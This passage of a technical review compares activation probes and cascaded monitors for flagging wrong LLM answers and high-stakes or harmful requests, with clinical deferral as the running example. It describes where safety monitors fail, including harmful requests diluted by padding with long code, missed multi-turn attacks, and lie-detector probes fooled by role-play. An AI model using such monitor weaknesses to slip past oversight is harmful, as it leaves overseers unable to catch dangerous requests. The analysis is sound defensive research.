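For the news summaries, the last three levels are reversed, so that "another task" means answering questions.

The table gives results for SAPLMA on a middle layer, the probe that transferred best overall. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, not a linear probe. The last row gives maximum sequence probability (MSP), the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in its answer. MSP requires no training, so a change in training data can't affect it. All figures are PRR, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

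| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, another task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, another task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
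| None (MSP) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, training a probe gains very little. The probe beats MSP by 0.06 on Llama when the training data match the test data, but does worse than MSP after every shift. On Gemma it does worse even without a shift. Stacey and colleagues tried ten other methods, including probes on the model's attention patterns and hybrids that combine a probe with MSP. Only one, a hybrid, beat MSP after any shift, by 0.02 on Llama after the mildest one. An attention-based probe that matched SAPLMA's 0.63 without a shift fell to 0.17 after the mildest shift.

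Long answers are closer to the summaries and explanations that a hospital might want. For long answers, the probe clearly beats MSP on the dataset it was trained on but falls to near chance after any shift. MSP is at chance throughout, perhaps because a long answer can be worded in many ways and its probability depends partly on the wording. None of the other untrained methods averaged more than 0.10.

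More elaborate training didn't fix the problem either. Stacey and colleagues tested a probe that Obeso and colleagues (2025) had trained on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and facts, while also adjusting the language model. It scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The comparison is a little unfair because Obeso and colleagues built the probe to flag individual claims, and the test treated each answer as a single claim.

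### Design choices that matter only after a shift

The next table shows how changing the probe affects PRR, averaged over both models and over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The first row is the SAPLMA setup from above, and the next three rows each change one thing about it. The linear probes use the same activations as the first row.

| Probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Several datasets, another task |
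|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer, average of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer instead | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Last answer token instead | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Last input token instead | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, least squares with L2 penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

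On familiar data, a probe that averages the answer tokens scores 0.58 and one that reads only the last answer token scores 0.57, so a builder who tests only on that data has no reason to prefer either. On another task, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09. Middle layers were also the safest choice in most of the six models that Stacey and colleagues checked, although a small Qwen model did better with later ones. Azizian and colleagues read single tokens at the end of the answer, from the last layer or from three quarters of the way up the model, so their results may understate how well a carefully designed probe transfers. Probes that read only the last input token, as Ashok and May's do, also use one of the weaker positions in this table.

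A linear probe's performance depends on the fitting method. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, gives a probe about as robust as SAPLMA. Solving the least-squares equations exactly gives a much worse one. With more weights than examples, the exact solution can reproduce the noise in the training scores, while gradient descent probably stops well before doing so. These probes are all linear regressions on graded scores, so the benchmark doesn't directly test a logistic probe trained on right and wrong answers. But it gives no reason to expect that a logistic probe would transfer better than SAPLMA.

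More data of the same kind helped little. Quadrupling the training set raised Llama's average from 0.36 to 0.40 with nine other datasets and from 0.30 to 0.32 with another task, but doubling it lowered the other-task average to 0.17. Some of this variation is due to chance, since the other-task score on SciQ had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five random seeds. Small differences between levels therefore mean little.

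Labels matter most for long answers, where part of the drop in probe performance comes from how correctness is measured. By default, ProbeDrift labels answers with AlignScore, which uses a small language model to rate from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with a reference. Stacey and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as the judge, using the same judge for training and test labels. With AlignScore, a probe on Llama scored 0.39 on PubMedQA when trained on that dataset, but 0.04 when trained on nine others. With GPT-5's ratings, the scores were 0.69 and 0.31, and a probe trained on summaries scored 0.46.

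AlignScore and GPT-5's ratings evidently differ on which long answers are good, because a probe trained on GPT-5's ratings scored −0.08 against AlignScore even on the dataset it was trained on. A member of Stacey's team compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets without seeing the scores. On short answers, both measures agreed with that person's preferences at 0.80 or better, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. On XSum's summaries, agreement was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5. Using the better judge doesn't remove the problem, because the AlignScore-trained probe still fell from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14 when GPT-5 graded the test answers in all three long-answer sets.

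### Why a refitted probe works again

To see what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues reduced Llama's activations to two dimensions with partial least squares, a method that finds directions that vary together with the answers' scores. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.54 when they fitted the directions on TriviaQA itself and 0.26 when they fitted them on nine other datasets. On PubMedQA, the corresponding correlations were 0.35 and −0.07. The directions that failed on PubMedQA had a correlation of 0.62 with quality on the nine datasets they were fitted on, so they captured a strong pattern in those datasets that didn't hold for PubMedQA.

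This pattern fits the concept shift described earlier. A probe refitted on the new dataset works again, but the old direction no longer ranks the answers correctly, so changing the threshold doesn't help.

The result also suggests that replacing logistic regression with a difference of means isn't enough to make a correctness probe transfer. With two classes, the first direction that partial least squares finds is the difference of means, apart from scaling. A probe using its first two directions still failed on PubMedQA.

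A sceptic could also argue that, if every dataset has its own shortcut, a refitted probe will work again by learning the new one. On PubMedQA, Llama sometimes replied with a bare yes or no, and AlignScore rated those replies low, so a probe could improve its score by recognising short replies. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these replies from longer ones was not enough for good performance. Among the longer replies, better and worse ones were still partly distinguishable.

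### Probes that detect the format

Sometimes the shortcut a probe learns is to recognize the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A logistic probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they subtracted the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance for three types.

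The fall in accuracy proves less than Sahoo and colleagues claim. Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's identity also subtracts the label. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100% was uninformative. A hospital would have the same problem if most of its examples of wrong answers came from one clinic and most of its right ones from another, because a probe could score well by detecting the clinic.

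Drawing right and wrong answers from the same source avoids this problem, but style can still be a cue. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a small transformer, not a linear probe, to detect wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77. Combining the two worked better than using the text features alone, so the activations added some information, but the text features were enough to achieve most of the probe's performance.

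In 76% of comparisons in the same experiment, the probe gave a higher correctness score to solutions ruined by a single step than to solutions that were still recoverable at the end. A second probe, which read the same activations but was trained with different labels and settings, did so in only 40%. A score meant to rank errors by how suspect they are can therefore change its ranking when only the probe's training changes.

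Bürger defended a universal truth direction in 2024. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), he, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly when the same character gave both the right and wrong answers, so that a probe could not tell them apart by recognising the character. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

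### Changing one thing at a time

The main objection to ProbeDrift is that its levels change several things at once. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a new task usually brings a new domain, difficulty and answer length. The levels also don't run consistently from smaller to larger shifts. On short answers, training on medical questions alone worked worse than training on summarised chats alone for both models, although the medical questions were supposed to be the smaller shift. Few hospitals would train a probe on chat summaries and then use it for answering questions. Training on nine mixed datasets is more realistic, and the Llama probe trained that way kept 73% of its PRR on short answers.

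Code allows a cleaner test, because the same problem can have solutions in several programming languages. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge, yes or no, whether each program was correct. They trained a logistic probe to predict whether that verdict was right, which is the kind of target deferral needs. They compared the probe with the model's confidence in its verdict, which needs no training labels. One shift changed only the programming language, between Python, C++ and Java. The other went from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, to BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks use software libraries.

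| AUROC for whether the verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | gpt-oss-20b, probe | gpt-oss-20b, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| New language | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Same benchmark (LiveCodeBench) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| New benchmark (BigCodeBench) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Changing the programming language lowered the probe's score by about 0.1, and it still outperformed confidence on both models, though only barely on Qwen3-Coder. Changing the benchmark reduced the probe to chance. The language test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of language, since 42% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed their tests but only 24% of its C++ programs did. Still, the contrast partly supports the reply, because a narrow change damaged the probe less than a broad one, which can make a probe useless.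 The controlled study by Mishra and colleagues separates such changes for medical text.

Campos and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of the activations that determines the verdict. They searched for six directions along which copying the values from the model's run on one program into its run on another would also transfer the verdict. When the language changed, a probe using only those six values fell just slightly on Qwen3-Coder, from 0.76 to 0.73. On gpt-oss it scored 0.65 after the change, slightly below the ordinary probe, and on Qwen3-Coder it still dropped to 0.49 when they moved it from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. A probe on a signal that the model uses can therefore be more robust to such changes, but isn't always.

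Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better. Qwen3-Coder's probe scored 0.66 on BigCodeBench after training on LiveCodeBench, against 0.69 for one trained on BigCodeBench. It seems to have transferred because it mostly recognised hard problems. A probe applied before the model had written any code, when only the problem was available, reached 0.89 on familiar languages, as good as a probe applied after the program was finished. But when Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong programs for the same problem, the later probe scored only 0.55. On gpt-oss, the later probe did distinguish such programs, with an AUROC of 0.77, but this fell to 0.61 in a new language. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend using such scores to decide which problems need checking, not to choose between two answers to the same problem.

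## The case for the probe as a first filter, refitted locally and backed by other checks

A probe that fails on new tasks can still be useful if builders refit it on local data and use it only to select cases for more expensive review by a larger model or a person. The best evidence for this use comes from systems that detect dangerous conversations. It applies only partly to clinical deferral, where the probe has to predict wrong answers instead.

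### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe that flags conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages, starting from pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and type of user. In one pair, a teacher finds that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another wants to revive a school compost project. GPT-4o then turned each situation into a message, varying the tone, length, language and style. It also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages that it rated 4 to 7 or was unsure about.

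A classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "minor", and McKenzie and colleagues removed the messages containing the most predictive words. On real conversations, a word-based classifier did far worse than the probe, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But it still relied partly on single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until the researchers deleted "emergency".

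The probe reads Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 31 of 80, chosen by cross-validation on the artificial messages. It scores every token, and six methods of combining those scores into one were compared. The table's last column shows each method's result for four tokens with scores of 0, 10, 0 and 0.

| Pooling | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all tokens | 2.5 |
| Last token | score of the final token | 0 |
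| Max | highest score | 10 |
| Max of rolling means | highest average over any run of 40 tokens (here, 2) | 5 |
| Softmax | average weighted by e^(score/5) | 7.1 |
| Attention | average with weights set by a second learned vector | depends on that vector |

The attention, softmax and mean probes performed best, with small differences between them, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. Of the best three, only the mean probe is strictly linear, because the other two give each token a weight that depends on the activations. A builder who wants a linear probe therefore loses little performance by using the mean probe in this comparison.

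McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six existing datasets, which they balanced so that half the cases in each were high-stakes. GPT-4o supplied these labels too, so the results measure agreement with its judgement. The table shows results for the probes trained only on artificial messages.

| Dataset | Content | Test cases | Mean tokens | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | conversations with an assistant | 2,984 | 276 | AUROC 0.95 |
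| ToolACE | artificial conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 | many high-stakes cases missed |
| MT Samples | transcribed medical reports | 604 | 785 | the only set without low detection at 1% false alarms |
| MTS Dialog | doctor-patient conversations | 86 | 328 | poor calibration, few cases |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 | 170 | worse than almost every language-model monitor |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | AUROC 0.90 |

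The probe did well at judging how serious a medical report is, which is encouraging for hospitals, but the study did not test whether probes can find mistakes in a report. ToolACE shows a limit that refitting the direction cannot fully remove. A request for a stock price is routine in most settings but high-stakes on a trading desk, and the conversation may not reveal the setting. On Mental Health, the probe raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" and on posts about depression. Some of those errors are debatable, since one was a post that mentioned suicidal thoughts.

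### Good ranking and a strict alarm

The attention probe's mean AUROC over the six sets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on artificial messages. Asking Llama-3.3-70B directly about the stakes gave 0.929. If Llama-3.3-70B is already handling the conversation, the probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor adds about 16 billion. Probes also worked on smaller models, with a mean AUROC of 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B.

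But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes cases raised an alarm, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. These figures are consistent with the AUROC, which averages detection over all false-alarm rates. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.916 would imply detection of 35% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 87% at 20%.

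Suppose a ward has 1,000 notes, of which 70 are high-stakes. At the strict setting, the probe would flag about 30 of the 70, missing 40, and would also flag about 9 others. At a 20% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 61 of the 70, using the normal approximation, and 186 others. A doctor might not tolerate 186 needless alarms, but a larger model could check them. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend looser thresholds, with false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, when an alarm only triggers further analysis.

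Their calibration appendix gives another reason not to act on the raw score. On most datasets, the probes' scores were lower than the stakes that GPT-4o assigned. Calibration was worst on Mental Health and MTS Dialog, though the MTS Dialog curve is mostly noise because it is based on only 86 test cases. Most of the language-model monitors were poorly calibrated too, so replacing the probe with a bigger monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The test sets were balanced, so prior shift on a ward with few high-stakes cases could shrink or reverse the underestimate.

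### Combining stakes with the risk of error

A high-stakes case is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong, and a deferral system needs both quantities. With the earlier costs, an error costs 20 on an ordinary note and 200 on a high-stakes one, and a review costs 1. Let s be the probability that the note is high-stakes and p the probability that the answer is wrong. The expected cost of answering is then

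p × [200s + 20(1 − s)] = p × (20 + 180s),

so deferring is cheaper when p > 1 / (20 + 180s). The threshold falls smoothly from 0.05 for a note that is certainly ordinary to 0.005 for one that is certainly high-stakes. Four invented notes show how the scores interact.

| Note | s | p | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated chemotherapy dose | 0.90 | 0.010 | 1.82 | defer |
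| Clearly written warfarin dose | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.55 | answer |
| Muddled physiotherapy letter | 0.05 | 0.150 | 4.35 | defer |
| Clear physiotherapy letter | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.87 | answer |

A stakes flag alone would send the doctor both drug notes but neither of the letters. An error probe with a threshold of 0.05 would send only the muddled letter, so the chemotherapy dose would go out without the doctor reading it.

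The formula needs calibrated scores. If the stakes probe gives a note 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6, the threshold for p becomes 0.014 when it should be 0.008, and a note with an error risk of 0.01 is not reviewed. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that, among notes with the same p and s, the model errs as often on the high-stakes ones as on the others. This is false if, for example, the model is weakest on rare drugs that are also the most dangerous. A probe fitted directly to harmful errors would avoid the assumption, but it would need many examples of such errors, which may be rare. McKenzie and colleagues suggest combining a stakes probe with probes for task-specific errors, but did not test this.

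### What a few local cases can do

The evidence for refitting comes from another of their experiments. They took the probe fitted on artificial messages and trained it for 20 more passes over a small number of labelled cases from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 cases improved its mean AUROC, and with more cases it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted directly. A probe fitted only on the target cases did much worse when there were few of them. Starting from the artificial data helped even with 256 target cases.

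The starting point matters because each vector has 8,192 numbers, and 32 cases leave most of the probe's direction undetermined. A short run of further training keeps the probe close to its old weights except where the new cases provide evidence for a change. This is similar to replacing the usual penalty λ‖w‖² with λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ holds the old weights. Mixing the local cases into the artificial data and training once on everything worked slightly worse, even when McKenzie and colleagues included each local case five times.

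This is good evidence that a little local data can repair a moderate shift, but weaker evidence about severe ones. The refitting used no cases from Mental Health, the worst dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether refitting would have fixed the problem there. The language-model monitors also didn't get the same local cases, which might have restored their lead.

Collecting 32 labelled cases for an error probe can also take a lot of work. If a model is wrong on 7% of notes, finding 16 errors means checking about 230 notes. The hospital can't rely only on the errors that doctors find among deferred notes, because the old probe already rated those notes as risky. They would include no examples of the errors it missed, so some of the labels have to come from randomly chosen notes. The hospital also has to repeat this work whenever the model changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*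 (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, treats monitors going stale after a model update as a separate problem from how well they predict before the update.

### Which cases to pass on

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute scores every case and one that takes much more scores only some. They ranked all cases by probe score and sent the k% closest to the median to a language-model monitor. They averaged the two scores for those cases and used the probe's score alone for the rest.

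They routed by distance from the median because their probes were poorly calibrated. If a probe were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.5 would mark the cases where either label was equally likely. When scores run too low, those cases fall somewhere below 0.5, and finding exactly where requires labels. The median can be computed from recent scores alone.

Combining the probe with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that was given only the 40% of cases with probe scores nearest the median worked as well as running the Llama model alone on every case. Most combinations performed better than either the probe or the model alone, including one with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that performed worse than the probe. Adding the probe did not improve the accuracy of the strongest monitor, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but the cascade came close to that monitor's performance with much less computation.

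Routing around the median depends on balanced data, as does the median threshold that Luo and colleagues used. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes with 70 errors, the 200 notes around the median all belong to the group with an error probability of 0.01, so checking them would find about 2 errors. Checking the 200 notes with the highest scores would find 58. McKenzie and colleagues themselves advise against the median rule in a deployed system, where the flag is meant to send high-stakes cases for further processing.

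### Google's probes for long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that doesn't depend on the median. Its probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Most of the probes in the paper were trained only on short prompts. The test included prompts padded with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

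| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

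The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and code tokens each score −1. On its own, the request scores 10. In a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise code, the average is −0.999, almost the score of code alone. The attention probe has a milder form of the same problem, since its weights also sum to 1 and the tiny weights on a vast number of code tokens can add up to outweigh the request.

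MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions and adds up the results. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but every extra token is another chance for an accidental high score, which explains the false alarms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose is a compromise. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt and computes an attention-weighted average inside each window,

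v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is a token's score, αⱼ is its weight and the sums run over the window that ends at token t. The probe's output is the largest v̄ₜ. One odd token now has neighbours to offset it, while a short harmful passage still stands out.

Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error than training on short ones (2.38% compared with 2.64%) but cost 22 times as much. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a hospital, which would probably give misses more weight, might choose a different probe. The chosen probe also missed 26% of conversations whose harmful purpose emerged only over several turns. In medicine, a probe might similarly miss a problem that shows only as a slow change across ten notes.

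These results also limit the earlier finding by Stacey and colleagues that averaging over tokens was the most robust choice. That study averaged over answers of a few words or a few dozen. In a patient record covering fifteen years, one line about an allergy would barely change the average.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends it to a larger model if it scores in between. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. Past the point of lowest error, sending more cases to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. They estimate that a cascade could outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of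 the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

### When a second check is worth paying for

Two thresholds also follow from costs, in the same way as Chow's single one. Suppose that a check by a larger model costs 0.25, that it flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and that a doctor reads whatever it flags. As before, a review costs 1, an undetected error costs 20 and the doctor is always right. The expected cost of the check is

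0.25 + p(0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) + (1 − p)(0.1 × 1) = 0.35 + 2.8p.

This is less than the 20p cost of answering when p is above 0.020, and less than the cost of going straight to the doctor when p is below 0.23. In the example of 1,000 notes, the system would answer 600 directly, send 320 to the larger model and send 80 straight to the doctor. The doctor would read 131 notes in total, down from 200 under the probe alone. About 8 errors would go out instead of 12, and the total cost would fall from 440 to 379.

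The benefit depends on how many errors the larger model catches in the notes the probe was unsure about. If it flags only half of the errors among those 320 notes, 18 errors go out and the total cost rises to 562, which is worse for the hospital than not using the larger model. A second check also can't catch the 6 errors among the 600 notes that don't reach it. Only a random sample of those notes would reveal them.

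Published evidence is mixed on whether different checks make the same mistakes. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, combining a probe with a language model mostly worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes, but adding one small prompted model made the results much worse. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies agents that give away confidential information, reports that a second check on the same input adds little. It recommends a reviewer with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a check on the drafted reply. A hospital could follow this advice by giving the second checker laboratory results that the first model never had, because a second opinion on the same ambiguous note will often repeat the first.

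*Pre-Crime for Agents* also separates a lenient threshold, which sends a case for another look, from a strict one, which halts the agent. Builders have to set the strict threshold using harmless cases they kept out of training, because scores look cleaner on training cases than in use. Accurate alarms still don't guarantee better outcomes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate once its warnings triggered interventions.

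### Trusting the probe less on unfamiliar cases

A cascade relies on extreme probe scores even when the input is unlike the training data. Stacey and colleagues designed Hybrid Back-Off (HBO) for such inputs. It combines the probe with MSP, the model's confidence in its answer, and gives MSP more weight the further an input is from the training data.

It measures the distance with the Mahalanobis formula,

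D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. With a single activation value, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for how they vary together. Suppose two values each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean on a ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because values that normally rise together rarely move in opposite directions. (With 1,800 training cases and 4,096 values, Σ has no inverse, so in practice the formula needs a small correction or an approximate inverse.)

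HBO then works in four steps:

1. Compute the distance of every training case and of the new case.
2. Find the new case's position R in that list, from near 0 for the closest to 1 for the furthest.
3. Give the probe a weight of 0.5 − R, or zero if R is above 0.5, and give MSP the rest.
4. Convert both uncertainty scores to ranks within the test set and take their weighted average.

For example, a case with R = 0.2 gives the probe a weight of 0.3 and MSP a weight of 0.7. If the probe ranks the case at 0.9 for uncertainty and MSP ranks it at 0.4, the combined score is 0.55. If R were 0.6 instead, the score would be MSP's 0.4.

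This design trusts the probe very little. Half of the training cases are beyond the median distance themselves, so the probe would have no say on them. If new cases are spread like the training cases, its average weight is only 0.125. Stacey and colleagues report these PRR values:

| Training data for the probe | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
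|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Several datasets, another task | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| One dataset, another task | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| None (MSP alone) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, HBO beats both of its parts when the data are familiar. After the larger shifts, it equals MSP to two decimal places because it barely uses the probe. This improves on earlier hybrids, some of which scored below zero on the same tests. Stacey and colleagues used one dataset, SciQ, to choose between two versions of HBO, but the Llama results hold up without that dataset.

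On long answers, HBO discards a useful signal from the probe. The probe alone scored 0.32 on its own dataset with both models, while HBO scored 0.20 and 0.03 because it gave most of the weight to MSP, which was no better than chance. For discharge summaries, a hospital could instead use the distance to send the most unfamiliar ones to a doctor, with a cutoff far above the median so that ordinary cases don't all qualify.

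HBO's fourth step also needs the whole test set at once, because a single score has no rank. A hospital that receives notes one at a time would have to rank each one against stored scores from earlier notes. If it ranked each week's notes only against one another, a rule that defers the top 10% would send the doctor the same share every week, even when the model made twice as many errors.

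## Which changes of input break the probe in medical text

A hospital that fits a probe on exam questions and uses it on ward notes changes the writing style, the mix of specialties and the source of the text all at once, so if the probe fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Mishra and colleagues varied the three separately on four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B). On average, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.031 when the specialty changed and by 0.095 when the writing style changed. When the exam changed, it fell by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the exam. They conclude that the truth direction is largely stable within medicine but depends partly on how a dataset is built. Their control experiments suggest that the wording of the answers matters more than this conclusion implies.

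### The same question in four styles

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the 500 MedQA questions and their answers in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. The clinical note version of a question about right-sided heart failure reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?", and the colloquial version ends in "lol". Without guidance, the model tended to correct the wrong answers, which would have made their labels wrong, so the researchers gave it examples that kept the error. Two other models then checked the rewrites. Dropping the questions whose wrong answers had low fidelity scores changed the average loss by at most 0.0023.

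The main probe was trained only on textbook versions of the questions. It was tested on 100 held-out questions in all four styles, so the medical content of the test was the same in every style. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Style of the test text | Probe fitted on textbook style | Probe fitted on the test style | Probe fitted on all four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
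| Patient | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style for every model. Even a probe fitted on notes reached only 0.68, so the change of style between fitting and testing explains less than half of the gap between textbook and notes. Across the three unfamiliar styles, the textbook probe averaged 0.685, and probes fitted on the matching style averaged 0.735. About half of the 0.095 loss therefore comes from fitting on the wrong style. The other half remains after refitting, perhaps because a question cut down to a few abbreviations gives a small model less information.

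Mixing styles in the training data helped the textbook probe where it was weakest. Its score rose by an average of 0.061 on the three other styles but fell by up to 0.033 on textbook text. On notes, the gain was above 0.12 for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B but below 0.04 for the other two models. Variety may not explain the improvement, because a probe fitted on patient-style text alone scored 0.728 averaged over all four styles, compared with 0.729 for the mixed probe.

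The 0.095 figure also understates the loss to expect in practice, because it allows a different layer for each style, chosen on the test questions. A hospital with no labelled notes would have to choose its layer on textbook text, which gave an average loss of 0.160. Mishra and colleagues also used the textbook-chosen layer when they changed the exam, so the losses can be compared. A new writing style caused a larger loss than the switch to MMLU-medical (0.12), and not much less than the switch to MedMCQA (0.21). With a second rewriter, Gemini 3 Flash, the loss when the layer could vary was similar to Sonnet's, at 0.079 on a smaller set of questions.

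A difference-of-means probe beat the logistic probe on notes in all four models, by 0.070 on average. Logistic regression may have put large weights on small, consistent quirks of the textbook versions. This seems likelier than Mishra and colleagues' suspicion that the L2 penalty ties the logistic probe too closely to textbook style, since a penalty normally has the opposite effect. Over the three unfamiliar styles, the difference-of-means probe lost 0.075 and the logistic probe lost 0.095, which they treat as a match. The comparison probably understates the difference-of-means probe's advantage, because they read that probe at the layer chosen on textbook text, where the logistic probe lost 0.160. However, the difference-of-means probe started about 0.02 lower on textbook text. A small neural network gained only 0.037 on average over the logistic probe, which suggests that a nonlinear probe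 would not solve the problem.

To check that the results didn't depend on artificial text, Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe on 84 unedited questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit and verified clinicians had answered. Sonnet extracted a correct claim from each clinician's reply and changed as little as possible to make it false. Without refitting, the probe scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, close to its scores on rewritten patient questions. It scored 0.606 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.542 on Gemma-2-2B, where chance was within the margin of error. Because the claims were still machine-written, the test doesn't show how well the probe works on answers written by people.

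The probe's most confident errors on Llama-3-8B included a score of 0.000 for the correct statement that bromocriptine was unlikely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms. That error would only waste a doctor's time. The probe also gave 1.000 to a wrong answer that explained osteoarthritis as an immune attack on the cartilage, which would be plausible for rheumatoid arthritis. That error would let a wrong answer through without review. Plausible wrong answers made up five of the eight most confident errors counted in the patient style.

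### Specialties

To test the probe across specialties, Mishra and colleagues used the 351 questions that another dataset had assigned to one of 15 specialties. They fitted the probe on seven specialties, tested it on the other eight, and repeated this with five random divisions. AUROC averaged 0.784 on new questions from the specialties used for fitting and 0.753 on questions from the other eight.

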